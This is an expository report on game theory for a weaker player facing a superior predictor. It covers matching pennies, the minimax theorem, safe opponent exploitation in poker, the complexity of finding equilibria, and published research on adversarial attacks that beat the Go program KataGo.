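# Defenses available to a weaker reasoner facing a superior predictor

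## What does it mean to be out-predicted, and what can it cost?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its standard models assume perfectly rational players, each able to work out whatever the other can. In many real dealings, the two sides are less evenly matched. An online shop may have records of thousands of customers who behaved much like the one now at the checkout, and a poker program may have played more hands than any person could in a lifetime. The *predictor* is the party that forecasts the other's choices and acts on those forecasts. The *weaker reasoner* is the party whose choices the predictor forecasts well and who cannot forecast the predictor equally well.

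A reasoner is weak in this sense only relative to another reasoner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s for his proposal to replace the perfectly rational "economic man" with an agent that has only the information and computing capacity of real organisms. Every person and every program is bounded in Simon's sense. But two evenly matched players have little to fear from each other's forecasts, so the trouble starts only when one is weaker than the other.

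### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the smallest game in which forecasting matters. Two *players*, the matcher and the mismatcher, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails (their *actions*) and then reveal the coins together. The matcher wins 1 from the mismatcher if the coins match and loses 1 to the mismatcher if they differ. These winnings and losses are the *payoffs*, and the table lists the matcher's first.

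| | Mismatcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Matcher shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs in each cell add up to zero, so this is a *zero-sum game*, in which one side gains whatever the other loses. Most commercial and social dealings are *general-sum games*, in which both sides can gain or lose together. For example, a buyer and a seller both want the sale to happen but disagree about the price.

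A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. If the mismatcher is going to show heads, the matcher's best response is heads. But the mismatcher's best response to heads is tails, the matcher's best response to tails is tails, and the mismatcher's best response to tails is heads, which starts the cycle again. For any pair of fixed actions, one player would do better by switching.

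They can come to rest only by randomizing. A *mixed strategy* is a rule that picks among actions with fixed probabilities, and a *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Matching pennies has exactly one: both players show heads half the time. Either of them can guarantee an average payoff of zero this way, whatever the other does, so nobody can consistently outwit a player who sticks to the half-and-half mix, as Ohio State University's *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes, points out. (The minimax theorem extends this kind of guarantee to every finite two-player zero-sum game.)

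### What a forecast is worth

Suppose the mismatcher is a predictor who guesses the matcher's coin correctly with probability p and shows the opposite side. The predictor wins 1 with probability p and loses 1 with probability 1 − p, so the average gain per round is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

A forecaster who is right half the time gains nothing on average. One who is right 60 percent of the time gains an average of 0.2 units a round, or about 20 units over a hundred rounds, and a perfect forecaster gains the full unit every round. Even modest accuracy can therefore produce a large total gain if the game continues for enough rounds.

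Hagelbarger's *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956) describes a relay machine at Bell Labs that played penny matching against people by predicting their choices. According to *Beating humans in a penny-matching game* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019), the machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or about 53 percent, for an average gain of roughly 0.065 of the stake per round. It worked because people who are asked to play randomly tend to fall into patterns that depend on the results of recent rounds.

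Tian and colleagues built a more elaborate program and had 30 volunteers play against it twice, for 150 rounds each time. In one run the program predicted the volunteer's next move and beat 27 of the 30. In the other it chose left or right with equal probability, and its total stayed close to zero. The volunteers didn't know how the program decided or that its method changed between runs. The second run illustrates that the half-and-half mix protects a player from being exploited but gains nothing from an opponent's bad habits.

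A player who makes each choice in the right overall proportion can still be predictable. *Using Big Data and Machine Learning* (Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita, 2022) studied 2,589 pairs of people who each played 30 rounds of a card game. Each player holds a king and the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The red player wins if both show kings or if they show two different numbers, and the black player wins otherwise. In equilibrium, both play the king 40 percent of the time and each number 20 percent, and red wins 40 percent of rounds. The participants came fairly close, with red players choosing the king 35 percent of the time and winning 41.9 percent of rounds. But each player's next choice depended on their previous one, and a neural network trained on the records predicted later choices in games outside its training data substantially better than the standard behavioral models did.

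A predictor with more data can detect more of this. With a sample of the size usual in laboratories, a few hundred people at most, the network had no noticeable edge over the older models. Its advantage appeared only with about ten times as much data. But once the researchers had worked out which habits the network was picking up, they wrote a far smaller model that predicted almost as well and beat the standard one even on small samples. An opponent with little data can therefore still predict well if it uses habits already discovered in a large dataset. The players were online students and their partners, unsupervised and unpaid, and Hirasawa and colleagues measured prediction errors, not how much money a predictor would have won.

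### Strategy, coin and depth

"It can predict me" may mean that the predictor knows its opponent's strategy, knows how its opponent's coin will land, or reasons more steps ahead. People often treat these as the same, but a defense that is perfect against one can be worthless against another.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes knowing a player's strategy from knowing how its random choices will turn out. In the paper's setting, Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice can pay to analyze the robot first, for instance by reading its source code or running a copy. If the game is rock-paper-scissors and the robot picks each action with probability one third, learning only those probabilities doesn't help Alice. But if her analysis also covers the robot's random number generator, she learns its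 exact action and wins every time.

The same split appears in matching pennies. Suppose the matcher shows heads 60 percent of the time. A predictor who knows only this figure shows tails every round and gains an average of 0.2 a round. If the matcher switches to a fair coin, that gain falls to zero. A predictor who knows how the coin will land gains 1 a round whatever probabilities the matcher uses. Whether randomizing protects anyone therefore depends on whether the other side can see, copy or reconstruct the source of the randomness.

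Depth of reasoning, by contrast, is a way of arriving at a forecast. Researchers usually describe it in levels. A level-0 player does not think about the opponent strategically, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) cites an estimate, fitted to a large body of human play, that people average about 1.5 levels. Assigning each person a single level does not describe people well, however. In a dataset of 93,460 human decisions, *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) found that models whose settings could vary from game to game predicted people better than models with a fixed level.

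*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested language models against opponents that reasoned as deeply as level 9. But a deep reasoner can still be easy to predict. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), larger language models reasoned more deeply than smaller ones, but models of every size stayed at the same level throughout a repeated game and did not revise their beliefs about the other players as people do. An opponent that identifies a model's level once can keep using it to predict the model's moves.

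### Why out-guessing a deeper reasoner fails

Thinking one step further doesn't protect a weaker reasoner for long, because a deeper predictor can do the same. Suppose the weaker reasoner plays at level 2, and the predictor works this out, plays at level 3 and wins. The weaker reasoner notices its losses, guesses the cause and jumps to level 4, which beats level 3. But the predictor can see both the losses and the jump, so it moves to level 5, which beats level 4. The predictor can answer each further step in the same way, until the weaker reasoner can go no deeper and has no reply.

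A weaker reasoner faces a logical limit as well as a practical one. In the models used in *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), a player at a given depth of reasoning can represent only opponents shallower than itself. To model a deeper opponent correctly, it would have to contain a model of itself as seen from outside, which leads to paradoxes of self-reference. The player cannot get around this by trying harder at the same depth.

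In matching pennies, climbing to higher levels of reasoning eventually repeats the same choices. Tian and colleagues start from a level-0 player who expects the other to repeat the last coin. If both players have just shown heads, the level-0 matcher shows heads again. The level-1 matcher shows tails, the level-2 matcher tails, and the level-3 matcher heads, and at level 4 the cycle starts over. A predictor doesn't need to know whether someone is reasoning at level 1 or level 5, because both lead to the same coin. The program in the experiment exploited this. It grouped the levels that lead to the same coin, estimated after each round how likely the volunteer was to stay in one group or move to the other, and bet accordingly.

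A player who chooses by flipping a fair coin avoids being out-predicted because the choice doesn't depend on any belief about the opponent. The opponent has no chain of reasoning to extend, however many levels deep they can reason.

A deeper reasoner becomes more dangerous when the weaker side acts on its beliefs, because the deeper reasoner can then shape those beliefs. Alon and colleagues simulated this in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender proposes how to split one unit of money, and the receiver accepts or rejects the offer. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing. The receiver assumed that the sender was either selfish, in which case rejecting bad offers could push it toward better ones, or making offers at random, in which case rejection was pointless. The deeper sender opened with a generous offer that a selfish sender would hardly ever make. The receiver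 concluded that the offers were random and began accepting every one, and the sender then cut its offers sharply. On average, the sender kept 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected.

These were artificial agents that considered only a few hypotheses, so the percentages should not be applied to people. The mechanism is more general. The receiver could be steered because it reasoned correctly from its own assumptions. Alon and colleagues add that a shallow player can still notice that its earnings do not match its expectations, and can refuse to continue, without understanding how the trick works.

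### Commitment and the Stackelberg value

In general-sum games, a known strategy can benefit the player who uses it, although so far it has seemed harmless at best. A *commitment* is a step that removes or penalizes one's own later options so that the other side can count on what one will do. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates the value of commitment with a small game, in which the row player's payoff is listed first.

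| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, Up gives the row player more than Down whatever the column player does. The column player sees this and plays Left, so both get 1. If the row player instead commits to Down, visibly and irrevocably, the column player's best response becomes Right, and the row player gets 2. Announcing Down without committing to it would achieve nothing, because the row player would gain by going back on it and the column player knows that.

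The row player does better still by committing to a mixed strategy. If the row player commits to Up with probability q, the column player expects q from Left and 1 − q from Right, and so prefers Right as long as q is below one half. The row player then earns 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q, which is 2.49 at q = 0.49 and approaches 2.5 as q approaches one half. This limit is the *Stackelberg value*, the most a player can get by committing to a strategy first and letting the other best respond. At exactly one half, the column player is indifferent between Left and Right. The usual definition, which *Pure or Unstable* (2026) also uses, breaks such ties in favor of the player who commits.

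The row player's 2.5 depends on the column player knowing the probabilities but not seeing how the coin falls. If the column player could see the coin before moving, it would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and the same half-and-half mix would earn the row player only 1.5, less than simply committing to Down.

With ties broken this way, the best available commitment never leaves a player worse off than an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved a version of this that also covers the awkward cases with ties. This result applies only to the best commitment. A player who commits to rock in rock-paper-scissors and tells the opponent has made a mistake, and a weaker reasoner may not be able to find the right strategy or hold to it. Whether being easy to predict helps a player depends on the payoffs.

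A weaker reasoner has several defenses besides randomizing. It can play a strategy that is safe even when the other side knows it, follow a simple learning rule over many rounds, bind itself in advance, or refuse to deal. Consumers can also hope that competition among sellers will protect them. All of these defenses take the gap in forecasting as given, but the weaker side can also try to narrow it by withholding personal data or bringing in an AI adviser or delegate. Each defense can be judged by what it guarantees and what the weaker side must be able to do to use it.

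## What is guaranteed when interests are exactly opposed?

John von Neumann proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928) that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, each player has a strategy with the same kind of guarantee as the fair coin in matching pennies. This result, the *minimax theorem*, is useful to a weaker reasoner because the guarantee holds however clever the opponent is.

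The theorem compares two ways of playing the same game. Call the players Row and Column, and write u(x, y) for Row's average payoff when Row uses the mixed strategy x and Column uses the mixed strategy y. Suppose first that Row has to reveal x, and Column then picks whichever y hurts Row most. Now suppose instead that Column has to reveal y, and Row picks the best reply. Moving second looks like an advantage, but according to the theorem Row can get the same amount either way:

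max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)].

This common number is the *value* of the game. A *maximin strategy* has the highest possible worst-case average payoff, which is called the player's *security level*. In a zero-sum game Row's security level equals the value, so Row loses nothing if Column knows Row's maximin strategy. In the 1920s the mathematician Émile Borel suspected that some games have no value even when the players can randomize, according to the survey chapter *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*.

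### A worked example

Change the payoffs of matching pennies so that Row wins 2 if both players show heads, wins 1 if both show tails, and loses 1 if the coins differ. If Row shows heads with probability p, Row's average payoff is

- against heads: 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1
- against tails: −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p.

If Column also randomizes, the result is an average of these two numbers, which can't be lower than the smaller one, so Row needs to check only two cases. The first number, 3p − 1, rises with p and the second, 1 − 2p, falls, so Row's worst case is best where they are equal. This happens at p = 2/5, where both numbers are 0.2.

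The table also lists each strategy's *exploitability*, which is how far its worst-case payoff falls below the security level.

| Row's probability of heads | Against heads | Against tails | Worst case | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1.2 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2/5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1.2 |

Row should show heads less than half the time, even though heads carries the bigger prize, because Column also knows about the prize and wants to avoid paying it. If Row showed heads more than half the time, Column would always show tails, so Row would never collect the 2 and would lose 1 more often than it won 1. A fair coin, which was the best strategy in the original game, guarantees Row an average of only 0 here.

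Row's search for p is a small *linear program*, meaning a problem in which one maximizes a linear quantity subject to linear constraints:

maximize v, subject to 3p − 1 ≥ v, 1 − 2p ≥ v and 0 ≤ p ≤ 1.

The same recipe works for larger games, with one probability for each of Row's actions and one inequality for each of Column's. Zhang and Morsky (2024), in *A maximin based, linear programming approach to worst-case scenario control*, set out the general version. Row needs to know only Row's own payoffs to write it down, and needs no theory of how Column thinks. (Solving it can still be far beyond a bounded player when the game is large.)

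The program also shows why Row can't secure more than 0.2. If we multiply the first inequality by 2/5 and the second by 3/5, then add them, the terms in p cancel, leaving 0.2 ≥ v for every p. These weights are Column's best mix. By showing heads 2/5 of the time, Column holds Row to an average of 0.2 whatever Row does. In every finite zero-sum game, Column's problem is the "dual" of Row's in this way, and the two linear programs have the same optimal value, which gives another proof of the minimax theorem.

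Row doesn't need to play exactly 2/5 to avoid losing money on average. Any probability from 1/3 to 1/2 keeps Row's average payoff from falling below zero, whatever the opponent does. Zhang and Morsky call such a range a "safety band".

Some games have no such band for one of the players, because the value is negative for that player. Zhang and Morsky describe a bookmaker who offers bets on three outcomes, with net winnings of 0.05, 8 and 19 per unit staked. A bettor who wants the best worst case puts about 85.5 percent of the money on the first outcome, 10 percent on the second and 4.5 percent on the third, and loses about 10.2 percent of the total stake whatever happens. The minimax theorem guarantees a player the value of the game, but that value can be a loss, and this bettor would do better not to bet.

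### What the predictor must not know

Row's guarantee of 0.2 holds even if Column knows that the probability is exactly 2/5, has read the linear program and has unlimited time to think. It fails if Column knows how the coin will land, because Row then loses 1 every round.

Even an occasional leak is expensive. Suppose Column learns the outcome of Row's coin in a fraction f of the rounds and only knows the strategy in the rest. Row's average payoff is then

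−f + 0.2(1 − f) = 0.2 − 1.2f,

which reaches zero when f is one sixth. If Column sees the coin more often than one round in six, Row loses money on average while playing the "safe" strategy perfectly. The theorem takes it for granted that Row has a private source of randomness, and a real player has to get one from somewhere.

### Equilibrium and maximin coincide

Row could have arrived at 2/5 by looking for a Nash equilibrium instead of a worst case. In a two-player zero-sum game the two searches lead to the same strategies. If x\* and y\* form an equilibrium, neither player gains by changing alone, so for all x and y

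u(x, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y).

The right-hand inequality means that x\* earns Row at least u(x\*, y\*) whatever Column does. The left-hand inequality means that Column can play y\* to stop Row from getting more. So no strategy guarantees Row more than x\* does, which makes x\* a maximin strategy.

Conversely, any maximin strategy for Row and any maximin strategy for Column together form an equilibrium. Row's strategy secures the value of the game and Column's prevents Row from exceeding it, so neither player can gain by switching. Equilibrium strategies are therefore *interchangeable*. If a game has several equilibria, Row can play a strategy from one while Column plays a strategy from another, and the result is still an equilibrium with the same value.

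This spares a weaker reasoner from having to guess which equilibrium the predictor is following. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road do have to guess. Both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right, but if one keeps left and the other keeps right, they will crash. The guarantee doesn't carry over to games like this, where the players' interests are partly shared. For zero-sum games, *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a learning algorithm for board games and poker, describes equilibrium play as "perfect defence".

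### The price of safety

A perfect defense can win much less than is possible against a weak opponent. If Column shows heads every round, Row could win 2 a round by always showing heads, but Row's safe mix averages only 0.2, the same as against a perfect opponent. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, point out that in a symmetric zero-sum game (one in which the players have the same options and payoffs, so the value is zero), an equilibrium strategy that uses every action wins nothing on average, however badly the opponent plays. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example.

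Professional poker players now train with "solvers", programs that approximate equilibrium play, according to Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It*. Liv Boeree, a former professional, says that players who refused to use them mostly fell behind. But most players think competing at the top takes both equilibrium play and deliberate exploitation of opponents' habits. Some teachers recommend starting a tournament close to equilibrium and departing from it only after watching the other players for a while.

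Igor Kurganov, another former professional, notes that adjusting to an opponent's mistake makes a player exploitable in turn, and that players adjust less when they think the opponent is at least as good as they are. Adjusting less is sensible for a weaker reasoner, who should expect to lose if both sides keep adjusting to each other, but it is only a rule of thumb. Most poker tables also seat more than two players, so even equilibrium play there lacks the minimax guarantee.

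### Exploiting mistakes without giving up the guarantee

A player can profit from a bad opponent and keep the guarantee by risking only what the opponent has already given away. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm first conjectured that this was impossible, then disproved their conjecture in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), as Jeary and Turrini (2023) recount in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

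A "gift", in their sense, is a choice by the opponent that does worse than necessary against an equilibrium strategy. Suppose that in the worked example Column may also forfeit a round, which gives Row a payoff of 1. Column has no good reason to do this, so the value of the game is still 0.2. If Column forfeits anyway, Row receives 0.8 more than the value. Row can then safely play one round with an exploitability of up to 0.8, for instance by showing heads 80 percent of the time. If Column shows heads, Row earns an average of 1.4 in that round. If Column predicts Row's strategy and shows tails, Row loses an average of 0.6, but its average total for the two rounds is still 0.4, or 0.2 per round.

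The algorithms keep a running tally of such gifts and never let the exploitability of the next strategy exceed it. The tally has to exclude luck, so after each round it changes by the expected payoff of Row's mixed strategy against Column's action, minus the value of the game. When part of the opponent's play is hidden, as with folded cards in poker, the algorithms assume the explanation, among those consistent with the observed play, that implies the smallest gift.

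In rock-paper-scissors, and in the worked example without the forfeit, the opponent can't give any gifts, because every action does equally well against the equilibrium mix. A player who insists on the full value must therefore always play the equilibrium. The algorithms also need an exact equilibrium to start from, and no one has one for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10^161 decision points. Jeary and Turrini adapt the method to players who have only an approximate equilibrium, but they guarantee only that such a player does no worse than the worst case of its starting strategy.

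Müller and colleagues handle the lack of gifts by allowing a small loss. Their algorithm for symmetric zero-sum games has an expected loss over the whole match, however long, of at most the largest possible difference between two results in a single round. Against an opponent who keeps making the same exploitable mistake, its winnings grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

It does this by mixing the equilibrium strategy with a learning rule. At first the learning rule's weight is small enough that it can lose no more than one unit. If departing from equilibrium has gained an estimated one unit or more, the algorithm doubles the weight and starts a new phase, in which it risks two. After gaining two more it risks four, and so on. By the time it risks eight units it has gained 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, so it can be down by at most one.

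The guarantee of large winnings requires that the equilibrium use every action and that the opponent not react to what the player does. If the equilibrium uses only some actions, the algorithm can work with those, though it may then miss some of the opponent's mistakes. A superior predictor would react, so the guarantee of large winnings would not apply, but the cap on losses, which is what a weaker reasoner needs, would still hold.

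Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, set a cap on how exploitable their program's strategies may be. The program starts from equilibrium and counts how often the opponent takes each action in similar situations. It treats a difference from equilibrium play as a habit only when the difference is statistically clear. It then computes a reply to an imaginary opponent who follows these habits with some probability and otherwise plays freely. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that this kind of reply is equivalent to the best reply among strategies whose exploitability stays under some limit. Before using each new strategy, the program computes the most that any opponent could win against it, and discards the strategy if that amount exceeds the cap.

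Because this last step doesn't use the model of the opponent, a wrong model can reduce the program's winnings but can't raise its expected loss above the budget. The bound holds even against an opponent who knows the full strategy and adapts to it. It is looser than Müller and colleagues' one-unit cap because the budget applies to each hand, so losses could in principle add up.

Li and Huang tested the program in Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. Over matches of 800 hands against 24 scripted opponents, it ended up winning an average of 0.209 chips per hand more than equilibrium play would. A player with perfect knowledge of the opponents would have won 1.169. A cruder method used the same opponent model but played the best response to it half the time. It won slightly more, 0.227, but its exploitability at one point reached 2.04, nearly 14 times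 the budget. The scripted opponents never exploited this weakness, so it didn't show in the method's winnings.

Another opponent in the study played badly on purpose until the program began exploiting its mistakes, then switched to the best response. This is a poker version of the generous opening offer that misled the receiver in Alon and colleagues' simulation. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand with the budget in place and 1.25 without it. Across three games and 36,000 hands against adaptive opponents, Li and Huang found no case in which the expected loss exceeded the computed bound by more than rounding error.

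Collecting enough evidence took the longest. If an opponent takes some action 28 percent of the time when the equilibrium frequency is 10 percent, the program needs on the order of a thousand observations to be sure, but 800 hands provide only tens for each type of situation. Among 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and spread out, it found exploitable mistakes in one after 800 hands and in seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.3 chips per hand to a perfect exploiter, but the program won nothing from them in 800 hands because the situations where they blundered came up too rarely.

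## Why can a bounded player often not find the safe strategy?

The minimax theorem guarantees that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a safe strategy, but this doesn't help a player who can't find it.

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with its size. A method runs in *polynomial time* if the steps grow no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. Growth is *exponential* if each small increase in size multiplies the steps, which soon makes large cases impractical to solve. A player who can write down the whole payoff table of a zero-sum game can find a maximin strategy by solving a linear program. This takes polynomial time, so it is fairly quick even if the table has thousands of rows. But most real games take several moves, which makes their tables enormous.

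### From the payoff table to the game tree

Kuhn poker, a game from 1950, is small enough to enumerate. Two players each put in a dollar and receive one card from a deck of n cards, usually three. The first player bets another dollar or checks. If the first player bets, the second calls or folds. If the first player checks, the second can check, which ends the hand, or bet, and then the first calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

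For each card, the first player must plan whether to bet at the start and whether to call if the second player bets after a check. With n cards, that makes 2n yes-or-no decisions. Each row of the payoff table is a plan that settles all of them, so the table has 2^(2n), or 4^n, rows. That is 64 rows with three cards, about 67 million with 13, and about 2 × 10^31 with a full deck of 52.

The *game tree*, a diagram of every possible course of play, grows much more slowly. There are n(n − 1) ways to deal the cards, and each deal can play out in five ways, so the 52-card game has just 13,260 possible endings. Koller and Megiddo (1992), in *The Complexity of Two-Person Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form*, proved that a maximin strategy can be found in time polynomial in the size of the tree, as long as the players never forget what they knew or did. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard when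 players do forget, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. A poor memory therefore makes a safe strategy harder to find as well as harder to carry out.

Bernhard von Stengel's *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (1996) sets out a compact linear program for such games, called the *sequence form*. Its unknowns are sequences of a player's own moves instead of complete plans. The first player in Kuhn poker has four sequences for each card: bet, check, check then call, and check then fold. Write r for the probability that the player makes all the moves in a sequence, provided the opponent's moves allow it. For each card,

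r(bet) + r(check) = 1

r(check, call) + r(check, fold) = r(check).

These constraints are linear, and so is the player's average payoff against any given opponent. If the unknowns were the separate probabilities of checking and of calling, the payoff would contain their product, and linear programming wouldn't work. The player calculates the probability of calling after checking by dividing r(check, call) by r(check). With 52 cards, the first player must find 208 numbers instead of 2 × 10^31.

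### Chess and Go

The sequence form helps only if the game tree is small enough to handle. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of possible states in Go at about 10^172.

In chess and Go, unlike poker, both players see the whole board, so a safe strategy doesn't need to randomize. Some fixed plan guarantees the best achievable result even against an opponent who knows it. In principle, a player could find this plan by working backward from the final positions, but there are far too many positions for this.

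Two well-known theorems seem to explain why. *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n × n Chess Requires Time Exponential in n* (Fraenkel and Lichtenstein, 1981) proves the claim in its title, and *The Complexity of Go* (Robson, 1983) proves a similar result for Go under Japanese-style rules. Both games are EXPTIME-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time and no polynomial-time method can solve them.

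But these theorems describe how the work grows as the board gets larger. They imply nothing about 8 × 8 chess or 19 × 19 Go, because a fixed board has a fixed number of positions and might allow a shortcut. Checkers is also EXPTIME-complete on boards of arbitrary size, yet *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer et al., 2007) showed that perfect play on the ordinary board leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and the computation took many computers and 18 years. Chess and Go remain unsolved because they are far larger and nobody knows a good enough shortcut.

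### What it took to solve a real poker game

In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues computed a nearly perfect strategy for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. No other poker game that people play competitively had been solved to this standard before. The game has about 3 × 10^14 decision points, or 1.4 × 10^13 after merging hands that differ only in their suits.

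Even the sequence form was too large to solve directly, so the program played against itself and, at every decision point, shifted toward the actions that would have earned more. This took 4,800 processor cores 68.5 days, or about 900 years for a single core. The resulting strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, below the threshold of one thousandth that Bowling and colleagues had set. At that threshold, an opponent who knew the strategy and played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years still couldn't be statistically confident of coming out ahead.

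Checking how safe a strategy is can also take a lot of computation, because it requires finding the best response to that strategy across the whole game tree. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) describes new software that measures exploitability exactly in five hidden-information games with up to 30 billion states, including versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. Researchers had typically made such measurements in games 100,000 times smaller.

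The results showed that neural networks trained with general-purpose methods were less exploitable than networks trained with algorithms designed to find equilibria. Researchers had believed the opposite for years, partly because they had no good way to check. When a game is too large to measure exploitability exactly, they can train an attacker against the strategy and see how much the attacker wins. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker might win more.

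### Strong programs that lose to weak players

Wang and colleagues tested whether playing extremely well is safe enough for a player who can't compute a safe strategy. They used KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human professional.

Researchers trained an attacking program in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This was its only advantage, and it could only make legal moves. In this report's terms, the attacker was the predictor and KataGo was the weaker reasoner, although KataGo was much better at Go.

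The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

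They trained a second attacker against this repaired version, and it found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 95.7 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (steps of search) per move, which is already a superhuman setting. Against the original version with ten million visits per move, it still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo.

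Both attackers beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, as in rock-paper-scissors. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage that would make a human professional practically unbeatable.

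Strong players of games other than Go can have this problem too. In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained an agent that consistently beat all 12 built-in characters of a fighting video game. But when two trained agents played each other, the researchers struggled to produce one that a specially trained opponent couldn't exploit.

### Repairing the programs

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in the middle of a ring attack. The old attacker stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 percent of games against the improved program at 4,096 visits.

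Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested two other defenses along with later versions of this one, and new attackers beat all three. The first of the other two alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The second replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

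| Defense | New attacker's wins | KataGo-style program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| Practice from attack positions, 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds, a different attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

The defenses made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. But training that attacker took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defender. Most of the successful attacks were new variations on the ring, which a human can learn to handle after seeing a few examples. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack is easy, but that a defender that must choose a strategy first and then face newly trained attackers is at a disadvantage. They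 suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because a program that plays only against an opponent with the same blind spots is unlikely to discover them.

This is a reason to be cautious about a more encouraging result from Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Their network alternates between the two designs and reduced the ring attack's estimated chance of success from 70.44 to 23.91 percent. But they measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, so the attack was fixed. KataGo has since adopted transformer networks, which misread complicated fights less often, according to *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. That is a gain in ordinary strength, but it doesn't show that they can withstand an attacker trained against them.

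KataGo is still hard to beat with ordinary human play. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favor. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that he won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory. The best human player needed a handicap to win by playing good Go, whereas the researcher who used the ring attack had been able to win while giving KataGo a handicap. The two faced different versions of KataGo, but the contrast illustrates that a program's overall strength is a poor guide to how badly it can play in its worst case.

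### Finding an equilibrium in a general-sum game

When players share some interests, even a game with a manageable payoff table can be hard to solve. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies, but his proof doesn't provide a fast way to find one.

Finding the safe strategy can be like searching a maze of one-way corridors. Each room has at most one entrance and at most one exit, and you start in a room that has an exit but no entrance. You can never return to a room you have visited, because that room would need a second entrance (or, for the starting room, a first). There are finitely many rooms, so you must eventually reach a dead end, but if the maze has 2^100 rooms, walking there could take longer than the age of the universe.

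Christos Papadimitriou defined *PPAD* in 1994 as the class of problems that can be turned into a search like this one, where a short program describes the corridors leading to and from each room. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009), Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is *PPAD-complete*, so a fast method for finding equilibria would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Chen and Deng's *Settling the Complexity of Two-Player Nash Equilibrium* (2006) showed that this holds even for two players. No polynomial-time method is known, and most researchers doubt that one exists, but nobody has ruled it out. As with chess, these results concern the hardest cases as games get larger, and many particular games are easy to solve.

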